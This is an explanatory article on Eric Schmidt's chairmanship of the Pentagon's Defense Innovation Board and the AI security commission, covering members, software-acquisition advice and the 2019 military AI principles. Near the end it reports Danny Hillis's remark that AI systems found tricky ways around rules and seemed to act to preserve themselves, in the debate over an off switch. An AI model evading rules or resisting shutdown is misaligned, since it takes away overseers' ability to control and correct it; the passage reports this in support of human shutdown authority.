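# Eric Schmidt's chairmanship of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, 2016–2020

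## Schmidt's two advisory posts: the Defense Innovation Board and the AI commission

The Defense Innovation Board was a group of business executives, scientists and academics who advised the US Secretary of Defense on technology. Defense Secretary Ash Carter created it in 2016, and Eric Schmidt chaired it until September 2020. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, when Carter recruited him. From early 2019 he also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up to recommend AI policy for national security. Neither body could make policy, but both let Schmidt advise people who could. He held billions of dollars in Alphabet shares at the time, and critics said he should not have held both the shares and the posts.

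### What the board could and could not do

The board was legally a federal advisory committee, a group of outsiders who advise a US agency under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires openness and a balanced membership. Such committees have no power to make decisions. Under the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense "may act upon" the board's recommendations but do not have to. The board could visit bases, question people and make recommendations, but it could not give orders, spend program money or choose contractors. Running the board cost about $600,000 a year, plus the equivalent of one full-time staff member.

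Subcommittees could develop recommendations but had to submit them to the full board, not directly to officials. The board debated and voted on them, and those it approved went to the Secretary of Defense. A Defense Department employee approved the agendas and called, attended and could adjourn every meeting, so Schmidt could not convene the board without that official. The board did some of its business in private. Ferdinando's *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting* describes a day when members held a closed meeting at the Pentagon, then moved to another building in Arlington, Virginia, for the public session.

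Members from outside government joined as special government employees, who serve part-time or temporarily, may keep their outside work and investments, and must follow a version of the federal ethics rules. The board's members received travel expenses but no pay. The Department of Defense's *Membership Balance Plan* rules out "representative members", people who sit on a committee to speak for an organization or interest. Schmidt therefore served as an individual and owed the Pentagon his own best judgment, even while he chaired Alphabet.

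Advice is a weak way to influence the Pentagon, even for insiders. In April 2018, Schmidt, a volunteer, appeared before a House committee with Michael Griffin, the Senate-confirmed under secretary for research and engineering. When a congressman asked about the sweeping powers Congress had given Griffin's office, Griffin answered that they were mostly powers to offer advice (House Armed Services Committee, *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation*, 2019).

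### Carter's offer and the first members

Schmidt had met Pentagon officials before 2016. He took part in classified briefings on cybersecurity in 2012, and in 2015 he attended a seminar that Carter hosted on technology in government. *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (The New York Times, 2020) gives Schmidt's account of what followed; Carter did not respond to the newspaper. At the 2016 World Economic Forum in Davos, Carter asked Schmidt to lead a new civilian board. Schmidt declined because he was busy and had no military background. Carter replied that the armed forces had fallen behind companies such as Google and Facebook in software and AI and needed somebody with Schmidt's expertise, and Schmidt agreed to lead the board.

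Firstpost's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt to head new Pentagon innovation board* reports that Carter announced the board on 2 March 2016 at the RSA cybersecurity conference in San Francisco, with Schmidt beside him. The Pentagon's press release, which appears in CHIPS's *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016) on a US Navy website, limits the board to matters Silicon Valley companies know well, such as rapid prototyping, data analysis in business decisions and cloud applications, and rules out any discussion of military operations or strategy. Reisinger (2016), in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation*, wrote that the board would also have no knowledge of operations. The release contains no such restriction, and within months Schmidt was sitting in on operational briefings.

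Carter and Schmidt chose the members together, so the chairman had a say in who his colleagues would be, although formal authority to appoint them stayed with the Pentagon. The release spoke of up to 12 people; the charter, filed on 15 April, allowed 15. Carter named a further group on 26 July, among them the control theorist Richard Murray, according to Perkins (2016), in *Richard Murray Named to DOD Panel on Innovation*. By October the list had reached 15:

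- from technology and industry, Schmidt, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Marne Levine of Instagram, Milo Medin of Google Capital, Michael McQuade of United Technologies and the computer theorist Danny Hillis;
- from universities and research, Murray, Adam Grant, Cass Sunstein, Eric Lander and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson;
- from elsewhere, Jennifer Pahlka of Code for America, Walter Isaacson of the Aspen Institute and William McRaven, a retired admiral who had led US Special Operations Command and now ran the University of Texas system.

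Two of the 15, Schmidt and Medin, worked for Alphabet companies.

The board first met on 5 October 2016, at the Pentagon, and presented 11 interim recommendations to Carter. They included creating a chief innovation officer post and an institute for AI and machine learning. Schmidt called this the "user research phase". The members planned more visits before settling on firm recommendations, and meant to spend 2017 tracking what the Pentagon did about them.

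### Access to the armed forces

That research had begun before the board convened. In July 2016 General Raymond Thomas, then head of Special Operations Command, spent most of a day showing Schmidt around its headquarters in Tampa. They looked at prototypes for a robotic exoskeleton and joined briefings on operations. On the drive to the airport, Schmidt told Thomas that the command was hopeless at machine learning and that he could solve most of its problems in a day. Thomas later told The New York Times that he was so offended that he wanted to throw Schmidt out of the car.

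The New York Times reported that Schmidt visited about 100 bases, in places as far apart as North Carolina and South Korea. He also toured aircraft carriers, nuclear missile facilities and the command bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain. Schmidt had already told the House committee in April 2018 that "we" had visited "more than 100 sites", so that count probably includes his colleagues' visits.

Schmidt told the committee that on a minesweeper he met a sailor who was beaming because the Navy had just upgraded his computer from Windows 95 to Windows XP, which dates from 2001. The sailor watched that screen for mines eight hours a day. Pentagon policy called for Windows 10, but Schmidt said he could find nobody up the chain of command able to fix the problem. He also described a secret briefing with the National Security Agency. The post gave him no power to make decisions. Most of what it offered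 was the chance, rare for an outsider, to question a four-star general and a minesweeper's crew and take their answers to the Secretary of Defense.

The arrangement could have lapsed when Carter left office in January 2017. Members' appointments needed renewal every year, and the charter expired after two years unless the Secretary extended it. James Mattis, President Trump's first defense secretary, kept both the board and its chairman. The Federal Register (2018) scheduled the notice of the renewed charter, which raised the membership limit to 20, for 18 April 2018. The day before, Schmidt told the House Armed Services Committee that Mattis and the deputy secretary, Patrick Shanahan, understood the problems he had described and were "very, very committed" to addressing them. As their adviser, Schmidt had reasons to speak well of them, so the renewal is firmer evidence that Mattis wanted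 the board, though it does not show how much of its advice he meant to follow.

### How the chairmanship ended

Schmidt's chairmanship ended on 15 September 2020, at a board meeting held by video. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020), Mark Sirangelo, a former space executive who had joined in 2018, welcomed the audience and thanked Schmidt. Schmidt was still listed among the 13 voting members that day, but Sirangelo signed as chairman. The minutes do not include a reason for the change.

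ExecutiveGov's *Mark Sirangelo succeeds Eric Schmidt as Defense Innovation Board chair* (2020) reported that Schmidt, Hoffman and Isaacson had reached the end of four-year terms. FedScoop's *Eric Schmidt and other founding Defense Innovation Board members depart* added, incorrectly, that the charter limited members to four years. The 2016 charter permitted two consecutive terms, as did the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Board* (2020), and FedScoop itself expected Tyson, a member since 2016, to stay on. The end of Schmidt's term explains when he left, but not why he didn't serve a second term, which he may not have wanted or the Pentagon may not have offered. Doubleday (2020), in *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon’s Defense Innovation Board*, wrote that Schmidt had "stepped down", which is consistent with either explanation. Neither the minutes nor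 FedScoop's report connects the departure with the complaints about conflicts of interest.

The board lasted a little over five years after Schmidt, its first chairman, left. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended all the Pentagon's advisory boards in early 2021, after Trump loyalists had received seats on many of them. Nextgov's *Mike Bloomberg named chair of Defense Innovation Board* (2022) reported that the former New York mayor had been chosen to lead this one. On 29 January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was merging the board with the older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The new board's outside members are still special government employees and can normally serve no more than two consecutive terms, but its leaders serve terms of only one or two years. The Defense Innovation Board's 2016 charter let a chair's term run as long as the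 chair's membership, up to four years.

### The commission Congress created

Schmidt's second post originated in Congress. On 20 March 2018, Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging threats, introduced a bill for a yearlong independent commission on AI and defense (Doubleday 2018, *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*). She planned from the outset to add it to the annual defense authorization act, according to the Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump*. The act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 included the commission, and Thomas (2018), in *Trump Signs National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, credits Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

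The commission differed from the board in nearly every respect except that it, too, could only recommend.

| | Defense Innovation Board | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Defense Secretary Carter, 2016 | Congress, by a law of August 2018 |
| Recipients of its advice | Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense | The President and Congress |
| Who picked the members | The Pentagon; Carter and Schmidt chose the first group | Congressional leaders (12), the Pentagon (2), the Commerce Department (1) |
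| Size | Up to 15, then up to 20 | 15 |
| Lifetime | 2016 to 2026 | 2018 to October 2021 |
| Schmidt as chair | 2016 to September 2020 | By January 2019 to October 2021 |

Inside Defense used congressional records to work out who had appointed whom to the AI commission. The Pentagon gave its two seats to William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore, who was about to take over AI at Google Cloud. Representative Mac Thornberry of Texas, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt and announced the choice in November 2018.

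### From one chair to the other

Thornberry had presided when Schmidt testified on 17 April 2018, and called the two witnesses "superbly qualified". He said Schmidt was there only in his capacity with the board, but in his written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018), Schmidt said he was testifying as an interested citizen, not as chairman of the board or a director of Alphabet. He still drew on the board's base visits and pressed its proposal for an AI center inside the Pentagon. When Stefanik asked him how the military could keep pace with China in AI, he replied that AI was his own first priority.

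Stefanik's bill to create the commission was already four weeks old at the time of this hearing, so the idea did not originate there. Schmidt wanted the center, and he did not ask for a commission in either his written statement or his exchange with Stefanik. But the hearing put him, as the board's chairman and an advocate of military AI, in front of the man who would have a commission seat to fill seven months later.

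It is unclear whether chairing the board got Schmidt his seat on the AI commission. Thornberry's appointment of Schmidt and the hearing are both on record, but none of these accounts includes Thornberry's reasons. Inside Defense noted at the time that Schmidt was already heavily involved in advising the Pentagon on AI as the board's chairman, so the post is a plausible credential, though a former chief executive of Google might have been appointed without it. The evidence is better that his seat came from Congress rather than the Pentagon, which had two appointments to make and gave neither to the chairman of its own board.

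The law left the choice of chair to the commissioners. When the full membership became public on 18 January 2019, Schmidt was already chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* reports this but does not describe a vote. It also notes that Google in effect had two seats, Schmidt's and Moore's. The commission first met on 11 March. The Washington Times (2019) complained that Democrats were leading it, since Schmidt had been a major donor to Barack Obama and Work had served in Obama's Pentagon. However, a Republican had appointed Schmidt to the commission.

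Schmidt belonged to both bodies for about 22 months, from November 2018 to September 2020. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB Public Meeting Minutes* (2019) list him as present at the Georgetown University session on 31 October 2019, where the board took up its principles for military AI. Four days later, the commission delivered its interim report to Congress.

No other commissioner appears on the board's membership lists from 2016 to 2020. The two bodies had looser ties through other people. As deputy secretary in 2016, Work was one of the two officials to whom the board reported. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, had been an aide to Carter. Thornberry left Congress in 2021 and later joined the board, as Inside Defense's *Defense Innovation Board membership includes Thornberry, Roper, Gordon* reported.

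### The commission's reports and its successor

Congress first wanted an interim report in May 2019 and a final one in October 2020, according to slides that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) released under a records request. Both reports came later. The interim report of 4 November 2019 followed more than 200 briefings and set out 27 preliminary judgments and seven principles. Two of the principles were that leadership in AI is a national security priority and that American uses of AI must respect American values, including the rule of law. By then, a lawsuit over the commission's own openness was under way.

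The commission's final report, published in March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Its largest request was to double non-defense federal spending on AI research and development every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, roughly the level of federal support for biomedical research. The commission also wanted a university to train technologists for government service, and green cards for everyone who earned a doctorate in AI at an accredited American university. Congress had already put most of the commission's March 2020 recommendations into the defense authorization act for 2021. By December 2024, however, Congress and the executive branch had carried out only about a fifth of everything the commission proposed.

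The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that would continue its work and extend it to other technologies, with money from his family's foundation. Much of the commission's staff joined the new organization. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Staff List* begins with Bajraktari, the chief of staff Michael Gable and the director of operations Angela Ponmakha. Bajraktari became the think tank's chief executive, and Gable and Ponmakha became vice presidents. Schmidt was again the chair, but this body answered to neither the Pentagon nor Congress. Work and Thornberry joined its board of advisers.

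## Advice on software and on adopting AI

The board thought the Pentagon bought software the way it bought hardware, and so got it late and then could not change it. According to the minutes of the board's public meeting in July 2017, board member Milo Medin said the Pentagon took four to five years to put a software-driven system in place because its buying process was meant for hardware. He had been aboard a Navy ship that still measured depth with vacuum tubes, probably from the 1950s or 1960s. The tubes still worked, but software that old would endanger the ship because people keep finding security flaws in it.

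In written testimony to Congress in April 2018, Schmidt said that most people who defended the status quo sincerely wanted to protect institutions they valued. He said they put compliance ahead of results because they gained little by trying something new and could suffer badly if it failed.

### The tanker schedule in Qatar

In October 2016, board members visited the center in Qatar where the US Air Force planned its flights over the Middle East. Officers there scheduled tankers, the aircraft that refuel others in flight, on a whiteboard. This took eight hours, according to The New York Times. Schmidt recalled thinking, "Really? This is how you run the air war?"

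At the July 2017 meeting, Lieutenant Colonel Enrique Oti described the project he had led to replace the whiteboard. Four people had been matching 40 to 50 tankers with 250 to 300 fighters, copying information between the whiteboard and an Excel spreadsheet. Oti already had money to redesign the software in such centers when Raj Shah, who ran the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, called him about the tankers. Oti put six Air Force programmers on the job, three of whom wrote software only in their spare time. They worked with Pivotal Labs, a company that builds software with its clients and teaches them how. Between December and March they built a prototype that cut the planning to minutes, and Oti talked to its users every day.

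The project cost about $1.5 million. Oti, the project leader, estimated that it paid for itself in seven days, because each tanker flight cost about $200,000 and better routes meant fewer flights. That implies a saving of roughly one flight per day. Nobody had been able to calculate how much fuel the old method wasted, so there was no baseline for checking the estimate. The savings are plausible but not as well documented as the faster planning.

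The board deserves credit for spotting the problem, but Air Force staff and Pivotal built the solution. Oti did not describe Schmidt as having any part in building it. Mary Witkowski, a Google employee in the audience at the meeting, was concerned about the speed and worried that the new tool might create security holes and give the wrong people access to its source code.

### Schmidt's warnings to Thomas and Mattis

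Schmidt's interest in military AI also drew on what he saw at bases. Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, who was on the July 2016 trip to Tampa, told The New York Times that Schmidt had noticed how much of the military's work consists of sitting and watching. That observation was more useful than Schmidt's boast to General Thomas on the same trip that he could solve most of the general's problems in a day. The boast was bluster, since the tanker tool, a much narrower job, took six programmers and an outside company about four months.

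In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, Schmidt (2017) argued that people watching an unchanging scene make mistakes, about a third of the time in some tests he cited, while a computer can watch for hours and alert somebody when something changes. He also complained about "turn and type", in which soldiers read data off one screen and type it into another because the two systems cannot exchange it, a problem that requires compatible software rather than AI.

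Joanna Bryson, an audience member, asked whether replacing thousands of soldiers with one vision system would create a single point of failure. An enemy might hack the system, whereas some of the soldiers would presumably speak up if they saw something odd. Schmidt replied that a human should stay involved in any use of force, and that making the system secure was a straightforward engineering problem. That was too confident, because he had said earlier in the same talk that the scientists who work on these systems cannot explain some of their failures.

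Schmidt gave his sharpest warning in private. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019) reports that at a lunch in June 2017 he told Mattis that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months. "Mr. Secretary, they're at your heels," he said, according to three unnamed people familiar with the lunch. He was using his own company as the measure of American AI, and the figure is hard to reconcile with his public talk that November. There he also described China as catching up fast, but he assumed the United States would keep its lead for the next five years, by which time China might have drawn level.

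### The twelve recommendations

The board revised its 11 interim recommendations of October 2016 before voting on them in January 2017. For example, it narrowed a proposed security review of every Pentagon system to weapons. The list below condenses the Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017), with the twelfth recommendation as the board approved it that July.

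1. Appoint a chief innovation officer to coordinate and champion new ideas across the Pentagon.
2. Make computer science a core skill, with its own military career track.
3. Encourage experiments, and reward managers who promote them.
4. Have US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency regularly check weapons for software flaws.
5. Set up a center for AI and machine learning.
6. Make more use of existing waivers and exemptions to buy things faster.
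7. Invest more in small innovation units, such as the research agency DARPA.
8. Obtain the source code for every system built for the Pentagon, and the right to change it.
9. Give each major command its own team of software developers.
10. Make computing power and bandwidth abundant, using cloud services and modern wireless systems.
11. Reward people who cut paperwork and simplify procedures.
12. Find new ways to collect, share and analyze data.

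The Defense Innovation Board's votes were unanimous except on the proposal for a chief innovation officer, which passed nine to one. Jennifer Pahlka, who had seen such officers in state and local government, warned that the post would achieve little without a budget and real authority, according to the board's minutes.

The twelfth recommendation mattered most for AI. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and Medin told the July meeting that the Pentagon permanently lost data whenever it failed to collect it from a returning fighter or destroyer. The January draft had called for one main storage platform for most of the Pentagon's data. In July, Michael McQuade, who helped draft the final version, stressed that the data did not have to be on a single machine, as long as authorized people could access it.

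On 28 October 2016, before the vote, Carter said he would carry out three of the recommendations by appointing an innovation officer, recruiting more computer scientists and investing in machine learning (Pellerin 2016, *Carter to Implement 3 Recommendations from Defense Innovation Board*). But by July 2017 his successor, Mattis, had passed the question of an innovation officer to his deputy. Ferdinando reported that the board later approved further recommendations, including a new career field for science and technology staff and technology training for senior leaders.

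### The board's part in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

*America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (Garamone, 2017) reports that Schmidt considered catching up in AI the most important of the board's recommendations. The geneticist Eric Lander argued for a center at the January 2017 meeting. He said that military superiority had once depended on nuclear weapons and would now depend on using huge amounts of data quickly. He compared failing to build expertise in AI to ignoring nuclear physics in the 1930s. Schmidt later made a similar comparison, pointing to the national laboratories that the government created for nuclear weapons and put under physicists.

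The Pentagon took almost two years to turn the idea into an office. In October 2016 Carter promised a "virtual center of excellence" that would set ambitious goals and give outside researchers incentives to reach them. In July 2017 Marcuse reported that the deputy secretary had asked the board for a more detailed plan for a center. In April 2018 Schmidt told the House Armed Services Committee that the center was under review and that he suspected it would happen. Tadjdeh reported in *Pentagon Eyeing AI Center for Tech Development* that Schmidt wanted the Pentagon to create it with one or more universities. The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center later that year.

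In October 2019 Schmidt said the board had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the center, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center. That description is fair, because the board publicly proposed a center well before the Pentagon created one, and a deputy secretary took the proposal seriously enough to ask for a plan. The New York Times went further and wrote that Schmidt had helped create the center, but no Pentagon official in these accounts credits him or the board with the decision. The board had also proposed a place to study AI and build expertise, whereas the Pentagon's center was meant to spread the use of AI across the armed services.

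### The software study

The board's most detailed advice came from its Software Acquisition and Practices (SWAP) study, which Congress ordered in the defense authorization act for 2018. Schmidt said in 2020 that the board had originally meant to write no reports, because it assumed nobody would read them.

McQuade and Richard Murray led the study and wrote it with Medin, Pahlka, Gilman Louie and Trae' Stephens. Schmidt was again not an author. After about 18 months of work, McQuade and Murray addressed the final report to him as the board's chairman, and he presented it to reporters on 3 May 2019.

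*Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difference between software and hardware. The Pentagon's buying rules took shape during the Cold War, when the great powers were building aircraft carriers, submarines and nuclear weapons. These are expensive and last for decades, so it makes sense to settle the design, build it, check it against the specification and then maintain it. Software, by contrast, needs changing for as long as anyone uses it, because users keep discovering what they need and attackers keep finding ways in.

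Most Pentagon software projects followed the "waterfall" method. Officials spent years writing requirements, then took bids and chose a contractor, who had to meet every requirement before the program counted as done. By then the users' needs and the enemy's tactics had often changed, so software that was exactly what the Pentagon had ordered could still be out of date.

McQuade and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to adopt DevSecOps, which joins development, security and operations in one continuous cycle. A team writes a small piece of working software, tests it automatically, including for security, and puts it into use. The team then uses feedback from users to shape the next piece. It can find mistakes while they are still easy to fix and release a security patch in days, without waiting for the next big release. The report's target was to get new software to users within six months and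 improve it every three months after that. To make this possible, programs would share computing and testing systems instead of each building their own.

The report argued that speed is the most important measure of a software program, and that skilled people matter more in software than in hardware because the best programmers are many times as productive as average ones. It also argued that software differs from hardware, though not all software is alike. From these three themes it drew four lines of effort and ten main recommendations, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DIB Calls for Revamped View of Software Development, Acquisition* (2019) also listed.

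| Line of effort | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Congress and the Pentagon rewrite laws and rules | Create separate buying procedures for software; fund each software program from a single budget item |
| The Secretary's office and the armed services build shared digital infrastructure | Provide shared systems for releasing software quickly; automate testing; let one organization's security approval count in others |
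| The services and the Secretary's office create careers for technical staff | Form software units in each service; give program managers hands-on training |
| The Pentagon and industry change how they buy and build | Obtain source code and the tools to rebuild it; treat security as a priority throughout; replace rigid requirements with lists of desired features and necessary interfaces |

The single budget item addressed a serious obstacle in how Congress funds software. Congress gives the Pentagon separate money for research, production and upkeep, which officials call different "colors" of money. Software work does not divide that way, because a programmer may repair a flaw and add a feature in the same afternoon. Murray complained that under the existing rules, a new feature could mean writing new requirements and taking new bids. He wanted the Pentagon to pay a steady annual sum for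 a capability and expect regular improvements.

The claim most open to dispute is that releasing software faster also makes it safer. McQuade and colleagues reasoned that small releases keep a team focused on essentials and reveal problems early. That depends on good automated testing and on officials who can tell good code from bad, and they acknowledged that the Pentagon was short of such people. Without them, rapid releases would carry the same risk that Witkowski had raised about the tanker tool.

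Very little of this was new, as McQuade and colleagues acknowledged in the first answer of their frequently asked questions. They wrote that a 1987 study of military software, by a Defense Science Board task force under the computer scientist Fred Brooks, "pretty much said it all". They hoped to do better than earlier studies by involving Congress and Pentagon officials throughout the work, and by attaching a draft plan for each recommendation and draft legislation for some. Under their timetable, every Pentagon software project would have moved to the new methods by fiscal year 2022.

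### What became of the advice

In May 2020, The New York Times wrote that Schmidt had helped produce reports and recommendations for the Pentagon but that "few have been adopted". It gave no figures. Schmidt agreed that progress was slow, though he said his military friends thought they had moved incredibly fast.

The board had discussed the same question two months earlier, because Congress had asked it to assess the Pentagon's progress on software training and management. In effect, the board was judging how the Pentagon had received the board's own advice. Murray said the work was going in the right direction but had only just started, according to the board's minutes. He could not describe the work because the plans were not public. Schmidt was harsher, saying the board was still "whittling around the edges of the bureaucracy", and suggested a new military academy to train cyber specialists.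 Pahlka agreed that the plans were too small.

A staff member then listed what the Pentagon had done about earlier recommendations. The clearest success was the Pentagon's adoption of ethical principles for AI based on the board's proposal. Other items were less clearly tied to the board's recommendations. The Air Force intended to invest $9 billion in digital and cloud systems if it got the money, and General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted software requirements written faster. The staff member said Hyten's aim "falls in line" with the SWAP study, but this agreement does not show that the board influenced him.

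The newspaper's verdict on buying procedures was too gloomy. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to create a software acquisition pathway, the first of the study's main recommendations, in section 800 of the defense authorization act for 2020. The Pentagon issued its full rules, Instruction 5000.87, in October 2020. The law was less demanding than the board's recommendations. It gives programs on the pathway a year to show that their software works in practice and requires them to update it at least once a year. The board very probably influenced the law, since Congress had commissioned the study and received draft legislation for such a pathway with it. But Congress had already shown interest in alternative ways of buying in an earlier defense act, so the board was not the only source of the idea.

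The proposal for a single budget category made less progress. When the study came out, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said her department was working with Congress on pilot projects that would each have one budget line and no extra money. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the pilots as an early step in carrying out the board's recommendations. In March 2020 Schmidt asked Murray whether the change would go through. Murray said Lord had made it a priority, but he was not confident that "anything concrete" would result. Congress approved a pilot beginning with a handful of programs in fiscal year 2021, which was much narrower than the general category the board wanted.

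Schmidt kept making the argument after he left the board. DefenseScoop reported that in 2022 he was urging Craig Martell, the Pentagon's new chief digital and AI officer, to tackle its software problems. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make the software pathway its preferred way of developing software. The pathway was already established policy by then, so the order is better evidence that the idea lasted than that the board was influential. The order also came more than two years after the date by which McQuade and colleagues wanted every project to change over.

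## The 2019 principles for military AI

The Pentagon took up the board's advice on the ethics of AI much faster than its advice on software. The board approved five principles on 31 October 2019, and the Pentagon reworded all five before adopting them on 24 February 2020. The principles apply to every military use of AI, from personnel records to weapons, but they do not forbid any weapon.

### Why the Pentagon wanted principles

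Brendan McCord, who led machine learning at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, announced the request for the principles at the board's public meeting in Mountain View, California, on 11 July 2018. According to C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018), he said the Pentagon's work on AI would cover ethics, humanitarian concerns and safety. He wanted the principles that year, but the board finished them about ten months late.

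The Pentagon also needed Silicon Valley's engineers, and Google had just decided to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video, after its staff protested. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019) wrote that Defense Secretary Mattis requested the principles because Pentagon leaders feared more such resistance. Klare worked for the Arms Control Association, which lobbied the board, but other accounts agree with his. Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) described the project partly as a way to attract technology companies to defense work.

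Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in February 2020 that "maybe we would have had a different outcome" if such principles had been in place when Maven began, with more openness about its purpose, according to a wire report that CIMPLE (2020) reposted. I doubt the principles alone would have done much, since nothing in them rules out a program like Maven. They might have reassured staff who distrusted the Pentagon's secrecy, but not those who objected to the work itself.

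### The 15-month study

Schmidt assigned the principles to the board's science and technology subcommittee. Its members wrote the text with the board's staff and Heather Roff, an outside expert who had published on human control of autonomous weapons.

The board held three expert roundtables in 2019, at Harvard in January, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. It planned a public hearing alongside each, but held only two because a government shutdown prevented it from publishing the legal notice for the Harvard hearing. The experts included Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI; Yann LeCun of Facebook; John Allen, a retired general; Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross; and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The board said that taking part did not mean endorsing the result.

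Officials also had chances to shape the text. About 25 Pentagon organizations, joined by officials from partner countries, formed a working group that met 13 times. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized the draft, and the board responded to their comments by revising advice that might have hampered operations. The board also ran a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses in a proposal, and a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through invented scenarios.

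The Defense Innovation Board consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments, according to its *AI Principles*. It started with 25 draft principles and cut them to five, Federal News Network reported in *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

### What the five principles demand

To see what the principles mean in practice, suppose an intelligence unit has a program that flags vehicles in drone video of a desert region for an analyst to examine. The program was trained on daylight footage.

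*Responsible* means that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for how the Pentagon develops, deploys and uses AI, and for the outcomes. The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* describes three layers of responsibility. Officials are responsible for designing, buying and testing a system, and commanders and operators are responsible for using it in combat. After the fighting, military justice can hold individuals to account, and international law can hold the United States to account. In the example, the analyst has to understand that a flag means "this looks like a vehicle", not "this is an enemy", and needs enough time to check.

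To be *equitable*, the Pentagon has to take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. The board chose not to use the word "fair". "In many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair," said Michael McQuade, who presented the principles, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*. An army wants an unfair advantage over its enemy, so the unit may deliberately make its program better at spotting tanks than cars. But if the program keeps mistaking farmers' pickups in one district for army trucks, that is unintended bias. The board expected this principle to matter more outside combat, for example when software trained on biased records helps decide whom to promote.

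The board wanted military AI to be *traceable*, meaning that the Pentagon's AI engineering should be advanced enough for technical experts to understand how a system works and how people developed it, with methods, data sources and design documents open to audit. A unit using a program to identify vehicles in video, for example, would need a record of where the training footage came from and who labeled it, plus a log of who used the program and for what. If the program mistook a minibus for a military truck, engineers could check whether the training footage had included enough minibuses.

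*Reliable* systems have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use". The Pentagon has to test and assure their safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as they are in service. Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions or inputs vary. The example program's domain is desert in daylight, so a unit that wanted to use it in snowy forests at night would have to define a new domain and test it there. The board admitted that existing test methods were not good enough for systems that keep learning after deployment, so nobody yet knew how to meet this principle for those systems.

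*Governable* systems do their intended job and can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption. A person or an automatic mechanism must be able to disengage or shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as by escalating a conflict. If a dust storm makes the program flag hundreds of rocks, the program should detect that something is wrong and either stop or hand the work back to the analyst. This matters more if the flags go straight to other software that assigns aircraft, because the error can spread before anyone notices. The board suggested borrowing the idea of "circuit breakers" from stock exchanges, which use them to halt trading when prices move too far.

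### AI, autonomy and the law of war

The board distinguished AI from autonomy. It defined AI broadly, as a range of information-processing techniques for carrying out tasks with a goal, so the term included old rule-based programs as well as machine learning. Autonomy is the ability to act without further human direction. A weapon can be autonomous without AI, and the board's example was Pave Tiger, an Air Force drone for attacking radars that the Pentagon canceled in 1984.

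The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once activated. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* notes that the directive does not address broader uses of AI. One such use is the vehicle-flagging program, which attacks nothing and so falls under the principles but not the directive. The board still borrowed from the directive, which already required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

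The law of war is binding, unlike the principles. It consists of treaties, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and customary rules, and it imposes obligations on people, not machines. A commander who wants to strike a vehicle flagged by an AI system must still decide in good faith, from the information available, that it is a lawful target and that the harm to civilians would not be excessive. The principles add duties that the law of war does not spell out, such as documenting training data. They also cover AI used in hospitals, supply depots and personnel offices, where the law of war often does not apply.

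### The vote and the off switch

Twelve voting members took part in the Defense Innovation Board's meeting of 31 October 2019, five of them by phone. According to the minutes, the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'", technical difficulties made it harder, and the members then approved the principles unanimously. The board changed the text before voting, which the minutes do not mention.

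The dispute was over the governable principle. The draft called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems but did not specify who or what would do it. Danny Hillis, the computer theorist, thought this was too weak. He said AI systems he had tried to govern had found "very tricky ways around the rules", and some had seemed to act to preserve themselves. He wanted an explicit principle requiring that a human be able to reliably deactivate every Pentagon AI system.

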